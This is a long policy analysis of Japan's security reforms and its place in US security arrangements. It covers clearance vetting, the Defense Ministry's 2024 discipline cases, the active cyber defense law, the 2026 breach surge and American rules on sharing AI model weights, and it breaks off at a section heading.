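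### Objections to vetting

The national bar association, which had opposed the 2013 law, also opposed extending security clearances into the economy. The privacy objection is that workers who have done nothing wrong must let the government look into their debts, drinking and mental health, and that the investigation also covers relatives who never applied for clearance.

The government's main safeguard is that employees must consent to being investigated. The Cabinet Office's outline of the law also lists a complaints procedure and a ban on using the results for other purposes. The employer learns the result, or that the employee refused, but not what investigators found.

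Labor lawyers and unions question whether consent at work is really free. An engineer who refuses may keep the job but lose the project that would have led to promotion. Employers may also want to hire only people who can get a clearance, and may start asking applicants about their health or debts to guess who would pass. The ban on other uses should protect employees from open punishment, but it is much less help to applicants who are rejected without a reason. The union confederation Rengo included the government's model company rules in guidance for its unions in September 2025, before any company had been certified.

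In the first year, three officials refused vetting and two others withdrew their consent, so civil servants, at least, can refuse. But in September 2025 an official at the Nuclear Regulation Authority misread the rules and sent the Cabinet Office a list that included personal details of someone who had refused. The government told every agency about the mistake, and one of the outside experts asked it to make sure that nobody suffered for refusing. The labor objection was still untested, because it mainly concerned company employees and none had yet been vetted.

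American officials have little reason to share these objections, since applicants for American clearances face intrusive questions too. But the objections could still affect what Japan can offer its allies. If good engineers refuse vetting, or companies avoid it to prevent trouble with their staff, Japan will have too few cleared people even though its clearance law is sound.

### The 218 people punished in July 2024

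On July 12, 2024, two months after the Diet passed the clearance law, the Defense Ministry announced that it had disciplined 218 people. The announcement showed how badly its people had been following the older law. The ministry's breakdown shows four separate problems rather than one enormous leak.

| Misconduct | People punished |
|---|---|
| Mishandling designated secrets | About 120 |
| Claiming diving pay for false training records | About 80 |
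| Eating at a base without paying, or allowing it | About 20 |
| Bullying by senior officials | 3 |

The rounded figures add up to slightly more than 218. A suspected fraud involving submarine repairs by Kawasaki Heavy Industries came to light in the same month but was investigated separately.

The ministry disclosed the first secrets cases, in the army and navy, in April 2024, then searched the whole organization for similar ones. It found 43 cases that counted as leaks under the 2013 law and 15 with procedural faults, but no sign that any secret had gone outside the ministry and the forces.

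Under the 2013 law, an officer leaks a secret by letting an uncleared colleague see it, even if the colleague never tells anyone. The ministry's remedies included better training, especially for senior staff, and an effort to eliminate human error in clearance checks. This suggests that many of the cases involved people doing secret work without a valid clearance because nobody had checked properly.

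Such cases are less serious than spying, but they weaken the protection that the 2013 law was supposed to provide, because vetting lowers the risk of a leak only if unvetted people have no access to the secrets. The pattern resembles the Aegis case, in which sailors passed data to other sailors who had no right to it. By 2024 Japan had had a tougher law for a decade, but secrets were still being shared this way. The threat of a long sentence probably made little difference to people who did not realize they were breaking the law. In a message to staff that day, Defense Minister Minoru Kihara asked, "Do you correctly understand the rules you must follow?"

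To its credit, the ministry looked for the other cases itself and published the totals, but its handling of the diving fraud was less reassuring. Navy investigators had arrested four people in November 2023, yet nobody told Kihara until late on July 18, 2024, almost a week after the punishments. Japan's promise to alert the United States at once to a possible loss of American secrets depends on officials reporting problems quickly within the ministry.

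The scandal did not visibly reduce cooperation with the United States. On July 28, 2024, sixteen days after the announcement, the two countries' foreign and defense ministers agreed to strengthen and expand the joint intelligence cell at Yokota. They also called cybersecurity and information security the foundation of the alliance. At the same meeting, Japan asked the United States to disclose more technical information so that the two countries could produce missiles together. That would give Japanese manufacturers access to more American secrets.

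In the longer term, the ministry wants to rely less on memory and paper to protect secrets, because human error had caused past incidents. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes a system to digitize and partly automate this work. In August 2026, more than two years after the punishments, the ministry was still requesting the system, and the request listed no price for it.

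## 2022 to 2026: active cyber defense and central control

The Defense Ministry's reforms covered its own systems, its contractors and the people who handle its secrets, but the December 2022 strategy's goal of matching or surpassing leading Western countries applied to the whole country. To reach that goal, the government promised "active cyber defense", Japan's name for monitoring certain communications data and disabling attackers' servers before or during a serious attack. It had no legal authority to do either for national security until the Diet passed a law in May 2025. Police and the Self-Defense Forces gained the power to disable servers on October 1, 2026. The monitoring, probably the part most useful against spies, was not due to begin until autumn 2027.

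### The breaches behind the law

News emerged in 2023 that hackers had broken into NISC, the government cybersecurity center that advised other agencies on network defense. asiapacific.ca's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* lists this breach first among the incidents behind the law and attributes it to suspected Chinese hackers. The breach lasted nine months, according to *cyber law passed in japan enables early threat response*, an online summary that credits the security news site The Record. Hackers inside NISC could have learned about other agencies' weaknesses.

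Hackers got into the space agency, JAXA, in 2023 too, ten years after an earlier group took technical data from it. MirrorFace, the Chinese group that the National Police Agency linked to 210 attacks, sent emails with infected attachments and broke in through flaws in VPN equipment. The police published these findings in January 2025, a month before the cabinet sent its bill to the Diet, which may have helped the bill's chances.

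Some of the other attacks had little to do with secrets. In explaining the law, the blogger Jxck (2026) mentions a 2023 ransomware attack on the port of Nagoya and a flood of junk traffic at the end of 2024. The law therefore had to help keep ports and power grids running as well as catch spies, and most of its provisions are better suited to keeping infrastructure running.

The government opened an office in January 2023 to prepare the active cyber defense bill, but its expert panel did not meet until June 2024, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*. The bill moved quickly after that. The lower house passed it on April 8, 2025, with the support of three opposition parties, and the Diet enacted it on May 16.

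### What infrastructure operators must report

The law binds companies that run essential services such as electricity, finance, telecommunications and transport. Dobell and O'Neill, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, estimate that it covers about 250 organizations in 15 sectors. These operators must tell the government which important computer systems they use and report intrusions into them, or face penalties. These requirements took effect on October 1, 2026, and operators have six months to register the systems they already had, according to *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), a report by the American security company Recorded Future.

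In return, the government can give operators confidential warnings through a new council. Companies join voluntarily and face penalties if they leak what they learn. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* explains that the government plans to pass on some threat information from foreign governments, including software flaws that are not yet public. An ally would hesitate to share such information with unvetted people, and at the end of 2025 the government had not cleared any company employees under its 2024 clearance law.

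The government can also ask software and equipment makers to fix flaws in systems that operators use. These requests are not binding, but vendors must make reasonable efforts to respond, according to law firm Baker McKenzie's guide for businesses, *Japan's Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025).

### What the government may collect

The rules on communications data depend mostly on where a message starts and ends.

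| Route | May the government collect data without consent? |
|---|---|
| Within Japan | No |
| Between Japan and another country | Yes, if it needs to analyze contacts with particular foreign systems to detect threats to Japan |
| Between two other countries, passing through Japan | Yes, if it would be hard to detect the attack by other means |

Collection without consent requires approval from the Japan Active Cyber Defense Oversight Commission, an independent body that began work in April 2026. Carriers must help unless they have a good reason not to. An infrastructure operator can also agree to share data on its own cross-border traffic and receive the government's analysis in return. Signing is voluntary, but an operator normally has to discuss an agreement if the government asks.

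Even when collection is legal, the government may analyze only technical data, such as internet addresses, transmission times and the commands that computers send each other. An automatic filter has to pick out the data related to attacks, and officials are not allowed to read the text of an email.

Technical data can still reveal much about an intruder. If a computer in a ministry contacts the same unfamiliar server abroad at 3 a.m. every night, the addresses and times are suspicious even if the messages are encrypted.

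Excluding domestic traffic could miss careful spies, who can rent servers in Japan, as the hackers behind the attacks on about 200 organizations did before Tokyo police acted in 2021. Foreign addresses sent 99.4% of the attack packets (small units of internet data) that Japanese agencies recorded, according to Recorded Future, but simple automated attacks presumably make up most of that total. By November 2026 some members of the ruling parties wanted to include domestic traffic, according to a ministerial press conference that Jxck quotes.

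### Who may disable a server

The police normally act first, even when the server is abroad. Specially designated officers may enter a server and remove malicious software if they need to act immediately to prevent serious harm. They need the commission's prior approval, except in an emergency, when they may notify it afterwards. If the server is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister.

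The prime minister can also order the Self-Defense Forces to work with the police if a foreign entity mounts a sophisticated attack on the government or critical infrastructure. According to SPF, this power covers attacks on the forces' own systems and on the American military's systems in Japan. So Japan can now help defend those American systems, which gives the United States some reason to warn Japan of attacks on them.

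The emergency exception may be very broad, because urgency is already a condition for police action. Officers who can show that they had to act immediately may often be able to argue that they could not wait for approval. The commission will have to decide how urgent a case must be, in hours or minutes, for police to act without approval.

Disabling a server can mean deleting a program from it or, in a more extreme case, flooding it with requests until it stops working. The server often belongs to someone who doesn't know that hackers are using it. Jxck cites an American operation against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had infected old routers. The US government remotely deleted the malware from these routers, whose owners had done nothing wrong.

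### An invented attack, step by step

Suppose that in January 2028 an engineer at a power company notices a maintenance account logging in at night from a server in another country. The company blocks the account and reports the intrusion to the government.

To find out what else the server has been doing, officials get the commission's approval to collect data on traffic between it and Japan. The filter keeps only what relates to the attack, and the officials don't read anyone's email. They discover that two other power companies and a water utility have been sending the server small amounts of data every night. None of the three had noticed, and the officials warn them.

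Before the police delete the hackers' control program, they obtain the commission's approval and consult the foreign minister because the server is abroad. If they learn that the hackers will shut down part of the power grid within the hour, they can act first and notify the commission afterwards. If a foreign government seems to be behind a sophisticated attack, the prime minister can bring in the Self-Defense Forces.

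Deleting the control program cuts the hackers off, but their malware is still on computers at all four organizations. Unless the organizations find and remove it, the hackers may be able to reconnect from another server.

If the hackers had instead used a rented server in Osaka, officials could not have collected the traffic between it and the power companies, though they might still have detected the hackers' connection from abroad to the server. If the same attack had happened in December 2026, the company would have reported it and the police could have disabled the server, but the government could not yet have used the new collection powers to find the other three victims.

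### Secrecy of communications

The plan stalled mainly because Article 21 of Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. Critics object that the state will monitor traffic in peacetime, including that of people it does not suspect of anything. An operator may agree to share its data, but the foreign customer or supplier at the other end does not, and Jxck notes that the law does not require the government to publish these agreements. Even if nobody reads a message, its addresses and time may show that an official contacted a newspaper the night before a leak.

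Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, a former defense minister, replied that the government would analyze only "mechanical data" under an independent commission's supervision (Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026)). The commission also reports to the Diet. An expert who testified on the bill argues in SPF's article that these safeguards leave "no compelling basis" for concluding that the law would violate the constitution. The Jiji story wrongly lists communications within Japan among those the government will monitor.

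The safeguards address fairly well the fear that officials will read private messages. They do less to address the fear that later laws will loosen the limits, and that fear looked reasonable by the end of 2026. Besides the calls to include domestic traffic, a panel of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in July 2026 proposed a law on gathering foreign intelligence that would extend wiretapping to national security. Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, objected that officials could listen without a warrant and decide arbitrarily whom to target.

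Opponents also worry about what Japan might do abroad. Japan Press Weekly's *Gov't strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) argues that another country could regard an intrusion into a server on its territory as a preemptive act of war. Deleting one program is far less serious than an act of war, but a senior government figure quoted by TV Asahi (2026) compared the new power to the ability to strike enemy bases. The duty to consult the foreign minister is the law's main protection against an unintended diplomatic incident.

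### The National Cybersecurity Office and the first two months

On July 1, 2025, the National Cybersecurity Office replaced NISC. Its head, the cabinet cybersecurity officer, holds the same rank as a ministry's top civil servant. The office coordinates the police, the Self-Defense Forces and other agencies. The cybersecurity headquarters above it now consists of the entire cabinet, led by the prime minister. The headquarters sets standards for infrastructure operators and assesses how well government agencies protect themselves. Japan now has a central body that can tell a ministry its security is inadequate, but the ministry still has to fix the problems itself.

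*Japan's Cybersecurity Turning Point*, by the consultancy GR Japan, lists false alarms and a shortage of staff among the system's problems. The economy ministry estimated in 2020 that Japan was short of about 190,000 cybersecurity workers. The ministry plans to double the number of registered specialists to 50,000 by 2030, which would fill only a small part of that gap.

On September 30, 2026, the day before the new powers took effect, Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, promised "the world's highest level of resilience", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). By early December, nobody had publicly reported that the police or the forces had disabled a server under the law. The lack of reports is weak evidence that they had not, because Jxck says that the authorities do not announce such operations. The public may learn how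 often they happen only from the commission's reports to the Diet.

GMO, a large Japanese internet company, asked for an active cyber defense operation after an attack on its cloud service in October. Jxck points out that the law has no procedure for such a request. A victim can report a crime, but the police decide how to respond.

The police also lack the monitoring that would help them find targets. Recorded Future says data collection begins on November 23, 2027, but that is the legal deadline, and the government could start earlier. If it waits until then, the power to disable servers will precede the power to collect data by almost 14 months. In the meantime, the police depend on victims' reports, their own investigations and tips from allies.

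### The surge of autumn 2026

The law took effect as attacks on Japanese companies rose sharply. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published these counts of reported breaches caused by unauthorized access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
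| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1 to 16 | 830 | 51.9 |

There were 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The victims that reported possible leaks in late October included Sony Life Insurance, the game publisher Bandai Namco and All Nippon Airways. Hackers used AI tools in many of the attacks, according to *Double Trouble* (2026).

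The figures probably overstate the rise in separate attacks. A company that stores data for others may report the same breach as its clients do, so one attack on a provider with 30 clients could produce 31 reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports a surge in such breaches. The table also counts reports by the date they arrived, and some of the intrusions reported in October must have started earlier. But it leaves out government agencies and most financial and telecommunications companies. Double counting alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase in the daily rate.

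Reports had been rising since June, and the 16 days in October were the new law's first, so it would be unfair to call the surge a failure of the law. But the law didn't cover many of the victims. A discount store or a game publisher does not run essential infrastructure, so its only duty to report comes from privacy rules. Recorded Future expects attackers to move towards organizations that the law doesn't cover, such as suppliers and foreign subsidiaries, because the government will have less information about attacks there.

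On November 6 the government announced an emergency package worth ¥10 billion ($63 million), about 1% of the five-year cyber budget for defense. According to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026), the package includes rescue teams for companies under attack, a team of experts who will use AI to find weaknesses, and more capacity to get into hackers' servers. The experts are supposed to work with AI developers in friendly countries. On November 27 the National Cybersecurity Office started an outreach team that contacts organizations likely to become victims and checks their systems for weaknesses, though it will have only a few dozen people (Nihon Jiji Shimbun 2026).

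An American official can learn little from the surge about how secure Japan's military secrets are, because a retailer's customer list and a radar's frequencies are on different networks with different protections. The stolen data could still help a foreign intelligence service, which might search it for officials with debts or engineers who travel often to China. ABC News also reports that the attacks hit government agencies.

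### A central intelligence bureau and an anti-espionage law

Japan's intelligence agencies had long been poor at sharing information with each other, a problem criticized in the 2008 NSA memo. Under a law passed in May 2026, the government opened a National Intelligence Bureau on July 31 to replace the Cabinet Intelligence and Research Office, which had little authority. The new bureau can require the police, the Foreign Ministry and the Defense Ministry to share information, and it serves a council of ministers chaired by the prime minister, according to Xinhua's *Japan launches centralized intelligence agency amid concerns* (2026), which relays Kyodo News.

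Yee Kuang Heng, a professor quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *New intelligence body meets in 'spy paradise' Japan*, called the change "much-needed streamlining". Critics object that the government strengthened the bureau without creating an independent body to oversee it. Active cyber defense, by contrast, has its own oversight commission.

A single bureau should make it easier for an ally to get an answer or deliver a warning. It also concentrates secrets in one place, so it could raise or lower the risk of a leak. The bureau's own networks and staff will matter more than its formal position in the government.

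Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called the bureau and the council only a first step. According to the prime minister's office, she told an expert panel on September 28, 2026, that Japan also needed stronger protection against foreign interference, better foreign intelligence and a published national intelligence strategy. The government was considering an anti-espionage bill for the 2027 ordinary Diet session.

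Part of the plan is a register of foreign agents. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that in November the National Police Agency proposed requiring people to register if they act on a foreign government's instructions, aim to influence Japanese elections or policy for that country's benefit, and carry out activities such as contacting public officials. The agency also proposed penalties for people who deceive or threaten others on a foreign government's behalf.

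The police are leading this work, which has annoyed other ministries, according to the magazine Facta (2026). Facta also links the bill to the Ohkawara case, in which Tokyo police arrested a machinery maker's executives in 2020 over exports and prosecutors later dropped the charges. The case is a good reason for precise definitions and outside oversight in any law that gives the police more power over suspected spies.

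### What would have helped in 2020

The duty to report incidents would not have uncovered the intrusions of 2020. It applies to infrastructure operators, but the hackers were reportedly in the Foreign Ministry's cable system and the defense networks. Reporting also depends on the victim first detecting the intrusion.

Monitoring cross-border data would have had a better chance of detecting the theft. Files stolen from a computer in Tokyo for use in China normally have to cross the border, and even encrypted traffic leaves traces. But Japanese officials would have needed a reason to look at the right foreign server. If the hackers read the diplomatic cables on a computer at the embassy in Beijing, their copies may never have passed through Japan.

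The traffic data could have been more useful after the American warnings. Anne Neuberger could not tell Japanese officials how the United States knew about the breach, and they could not easily confirm the breach themselves. If the Americans had been able to share even one suspicious address, the Japanese could have searched their own data for it without letting a foreign team into their networks. This would not work if the address revealed the NSA's source, but it would sometimes let Japan test a warning instead of trusting it.

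Disabling the hackers' server would probably have delayed them only briefly. Intruders with "deep, persistent access" would have had other ways back in, and they would have learned from the operation that they had been discovered. If the NSA was learning about the breach by watching that server, a Japanese operation could also have cut off this source of intelligence. The two countries therefore need to consult before either acts, which requires the United States to tell Japan more about what it is watching.

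Stronger central control might have shortened the year of slow progress after the first warnings. A cabinet-level headquarters that assesses every ministry would have made the problem harder to ignore. If one office had handled the summer warning about diplomatic cables, it might also have ordered a search of the defense networks before the NSA found the second breach in the fall. But a central office can also miss intruders, as the long breach at NISC showed.

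An anti-espionage law would have made little difference unless someone inside Japan helped the hackers. Members of the Chinese military are beyond the reach of Japanese police, and the 2013 secrets law already covered theft by hacking. The new proposals are better suited to the kind of spying that made Japan "spy heaven" in the Cold War.

Active cyber defense could also give Japan more to offer its allies. Dobell and O'Neill expect it to create more opportunities for intelligence sharing, and the United States might value access to data on foreign traffic that passes through Japan. In the sharing rule, this access raises the benefit of cooperation but does not make Japan's own networks safer. The reform most likely to have found the hackers in 2020 is still the Defense Ministry's threat hunting, which needed money and skilled people more than a new law.

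## 2024 and 2025: American rules on AI model weights and Japan's place in them

In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that put Japan in its most trusted group for advanced AI. Companies based in Japan and 17 other partners could receive the weights of the most powerful American models, and the chips to train their own, without individual licenses. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. The rule is still probably the clearest public evidence of how much Washington trusted Japan with advanced AI, and that trust seems odd given American doubts about Japan's defense networks.

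### The five security levels

Weights are worth stealing because they contain the results of all the work that went into training. The American research institute RAND (2024), in a report on securing weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could run a stolen model for less than half a cent per 750 words, with nobody monitoring its use.

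RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with guns. Anne Neuberger, who took the American warning to Tokyo in 2021, was among the experts RAND thanked. The report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures |
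|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that makes copying hard, a program against insiders, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
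| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The limits on outgoing data work because frontier models are so large that copying one slowly gives defenders time to notice. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second, a thief needs 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, and at a tenth of that speed the theft takes more than seven months. The experts disagreed sharply about this measure because some thought it would badly hamper legitimate use.

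SL4 is meant to stop attacks that the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. It requires a security team with experience against intelligence agencies, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that those countries care about most. Nobody may work near the stored weights unsupervised, hardware and software must be made in-house or come from extremely reliable suppliers, and protection must match what the United States requires for top-secret intelligence.

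In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed about the upper levels, with some believing that the SL3 measures would stop anyone and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. An SL4 rating is therefore an informed guess about what would stop a state, and is much less certain than an SL2 rating.

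Outsiders cannot easily tell how far AI companies have come since. A speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security*, given after RAND's report, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops. Any company where that is true falls short of SL2 on this point. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for AI data centers at the top level, which suggests that specialists are still working out what to build.

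Governments are not obviously safer. RAND's examples of organizations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security include several American intelligence agencies.

### What a second copy does to the risk

The settings RAND considered include a separate organization running a model on its own premises, which is how an ally would hold weights. RAND warns that an extra, less secure copy can undo otherwise good security, because a thief needs to steal only one copy.

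The risks of separate copies of model weights add up, much like the risks from an ally's networks, staff and contractors. If each copy had an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a given year (an invented figure), and the United States and Japan each held one, the chance of at least one theft would be about 4%. If the United States and all 18 partners each held one, it would be about 32%. Even an ally with excellent security therefore adds risk, which gives the United States some reason to limit the number of copies, however much it trusts each holder.

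### The January 2025 rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would have imposed the first American export controls on model weights.

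The rule covered a model's weights if the developer had not published them and had used at least 10^26 computing operations in training, including later fine-tuning. It exempted models less capable than the best published model, which anyone could already download. The bureau treated the amount of computing as a reasonable proxy for ability and promised to consider better measures if they appeared. It thought controls below 10^26 operations would be useless because such models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier.

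The bureau was particularly worried about weights because stolen weights could be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". It therefore controlled where companies stored them, but put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, which remained open to Japan and nearly everyone else.

The rule also covered weights produced abroad with computing equipment subject to American export controls. If a company in Osaka had trained a sufficiently large model on such equipment, it would have had to follow the rule before sending the weights to another country.

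### Japan's place in the trusted group

The 18 partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The bureau said it chose them because their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being diverted to forbidden users, and because their economies would encourage companies to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Outside this group, the bureau would normally refuse a license for controlled weights.

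A company headquartered in Japan could receive controlled weights without a license. It could also keep them at its sites in most other countries, though not in Macau or in places under an American arms embargo, such as China. Eligibility depended on ownership as well as location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo did not qualify.

To receive chips, a Japanese company had to certify that it would not pass them to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model. With the bureau's approval, it could also build large data centers abroad. It could put up to 25% of its AI computing power in countries outside the trusted group, but no more than 7% in any one of them.

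The exemption for weights required the exporter to make sure that the recipient had security protections in place. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* summarizes these as baseline security for chips and data, cybersecurity specific to AI, and standards for personnel. Companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet the conditions, which applied to the facility that stored the weights and did not require the Japanese government to show that its own networks were secure.

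Like Japan's security agreements, the exemption did not oblige American developers to send anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that developers closely guarded their most advanced weights.

### The withdrawal

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Steptoe, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* as defunct.

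The guidance that immediately replaced the rule was narrower, covering only chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes three documents: a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice on preventing diversion, and guidance on advanced chips from China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, the department also intended to write a replacement rule, but did not say when it would be issued or what it would contain.

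Japan therefore no longer had a formal place in the top group, but the controls from which that place had exempted it no longer existed either. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its policy on selling certain advanced chips to China and Macau, agreeing to consider applications case by case. An export order affecting access to American models followed in June 2026.

### Why Washington trusted Japan with weights

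The simplest explanation for the contrast is that the rule and the earlier warnings concerned different things. The rule was based on whether a country controlled its exports and whether its companies would be useful partners, while Lloyd Austin's reported warning was about military networks. A country can inspect its exports strictly even if its defense ministry fails to notice hackers.

This explains a good deal, but the bureau worried about theft as well as diversion. It wrote that some risk remained even in an allied country with robust export controls. It addressed the threat of hackers by setting conditions for each facility, so weak ministry networks did not have to disqualify a whole country.

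A second possibility is that the agencies disagreed. The warnings to Japan came from the NSA, the White House and the Pentagon, while the Commerce Department wrote the rule. But the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies took part in the review behind the rule, and the bureau said it had identified the trusted destinations with other agencies. Some of the people consulted presumably knew about the Japanese breach, and any objections they raised to Japan's inclusion did not prevail.

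Alliance politics probably played a part, though the list does not match America's alliances exactly. It included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defense treaty with the United States, but not the NATO members Poland and Estonia. The list does not follow cyber strength either. Israel was missing, although IISS had rated its security above Japan's in 2021. Taiwan's inclusion is especially hard to explain by physical security, since RAND counts a military takeover among the ways to steal weights.

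Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan all make advanced chips or the equipment and materials for them. Washington needed their help to keep such technology from China, so leaving Japan out would have put its cooperation at risk. However, the agencies' discussions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much this influenced the decision.

Trusting Japan also carried fairly little risk, because the exemption did not itself transfer any weights, and a developer that doubted a Japanese company's security could still refuse to send them. Japan's status is therefore good evidence that Washington trusted Japan's export controls, but weak evidence of how safely a Japanese ministry would have kept a model.

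### Models below the threshold

The limit of 10^26 operations soon became outdated. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. If the rule had survived unchanged, its controls on weights would not have covered these models.

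The word "most" allows exceptions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than the limit. The limit might therefore still have covered the few models that mattered most.

Fixed limits become outdated because developers learn to get more from the same computing power. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take 10^26 a year later and about 3 × 10^25 in January 2027. The 2027 model would be just as dangerous in the wrong hands, but the rule would not cover it.

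Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs of training compute for laws regulating large AI developers, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that regulators should also consider what a model can do. Another possible measure is how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures for this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code.

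For Japan, the gap would mainly have removed a safeguard. Japanese companies were exempt from licensing anyway, but the security conditions applied only to controlled weights, so a company in Tokyo could have received a frontier model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without meeting them.

### Japan measured against RAND's levels

RAND rated systems, not countries, so any comparison with Japan is an inference from the public record. The table lists some of RAND's measures alongside that record.

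| RAND's measure | Starts at | Japan's record |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent checks for intruders | SL3 | The NSA reportedly found the 2020 breach of the defense networks; Japan has since funded threat hunting |
| The American contractor standard NIST SP 800-171, or an equivalent | SL3 | Japan has applied its own contractor standard since fiscal 2023 |
| A program against insiders | SL3 | The Defense Ministry found 43 internal leaks in 2024, none known to have gone outside |
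| Protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence | SL5 | The 2013 secrets law covers this level, but only for certain subjects |

If the Washington Post's account of 2020 is right, Chinese military hackers got into Japan's defense networks and stayed, so those networks were probably below SL4 at the time. The breach alone isn't enough to tell whether they were also below SL3. By the same reasoning, the American agencies that Russian hackers entered through SolarWinds were not at SL4 either.

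Japan's reforms since then mostly resemble RAND's measures for SL2 and SL3. Threat hunting and better contractor security would help against criminals and some state hackers. SL4 requires specialized hardware and very restricted access, which would be impractical across a whole ministry that must exchange files with embassies and bases every day.

A facility for storing model weights could be much simpler than a ministry's network. It might be a single new building with a small staff, perhaps run by an American cloud company, and it could be more secure than the ministries around it. The security of the Foreign Ministry's cables in 2020 is therefore weak evidence of whether Japan could build one.

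Japan's difficulty might instead be finding enough cleared people, since no company employee held a clearance under the 2024 law at the end of 2025. The 2013 law allows stronger protection, but a ministry would first have to designate the weights as a secret in one of that law's subject areas. That seems feasible for a model used in defense but much harder for one that a bank or carmaker wants to run.

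### Conditions for allies that hold weights

The withdrawn rule was a detailed plan for sharing models with allies, and its conditions applied mainly to companies. Governments had a larger role outside the trusted group, where a country could receive up to twice its usual allowance of advanced chips if its government gave the United States suitable assurances that it would protect the chips. Japan did not need to give such assurances because it was already in the trusted group.

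An agreement could use RAND's levels to set more exact conditions for weights, such as SL3 for one model and SL4 for a more dangerous one. It could also let American inspectors check the building, much as security experts visit under a GSOMIA. RAND does not say which level a given model needs, so the two governments would have to decide. According to RAND's 2024 assessment, neither Japan nor any American company could have met a requirement of SL5 for the strongest models.

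Joint development would require different conditions. RAND later extended its five security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Developers can keep weights in one place, but these insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A Japanese engineer who helped train a model would learn some of them even if the weights never left the United States. Japan's vetting of people would therefore matter more than the security of its data centers.

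## 2026: Japan's access to restricted American AI models

On June 2, 2026, the Japanese government and several Japanese banks gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an American AI model so good at finding software flaws that its developer had decided not to release it publicly. Japan received only hosted access, so it could use the model but never held the weights. On June 12, the US government barred all foreigners from the model's successor. Japan's weak networks hardly come up in the public explanations of these two decisions.

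### A model that finds software flaws

The American company Anthropic unveiled the AI model Mythos Preview in April. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026), a Tokyo think tank, quotes Anthropic's claim that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and devising attacks. Because attackers could use that ability too, Anthropic limited the model to about 50 organizations in a program called Project Glasswing, whose members search their own software for flaws and fix them. By June, members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

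Anthropic was selective about access even within the United States. The first group to get access did not include CISA, the American agency that helps protect civilian government networks, and CISA was still waiting in June, according to Defense One (2026).

### Bessent's promise

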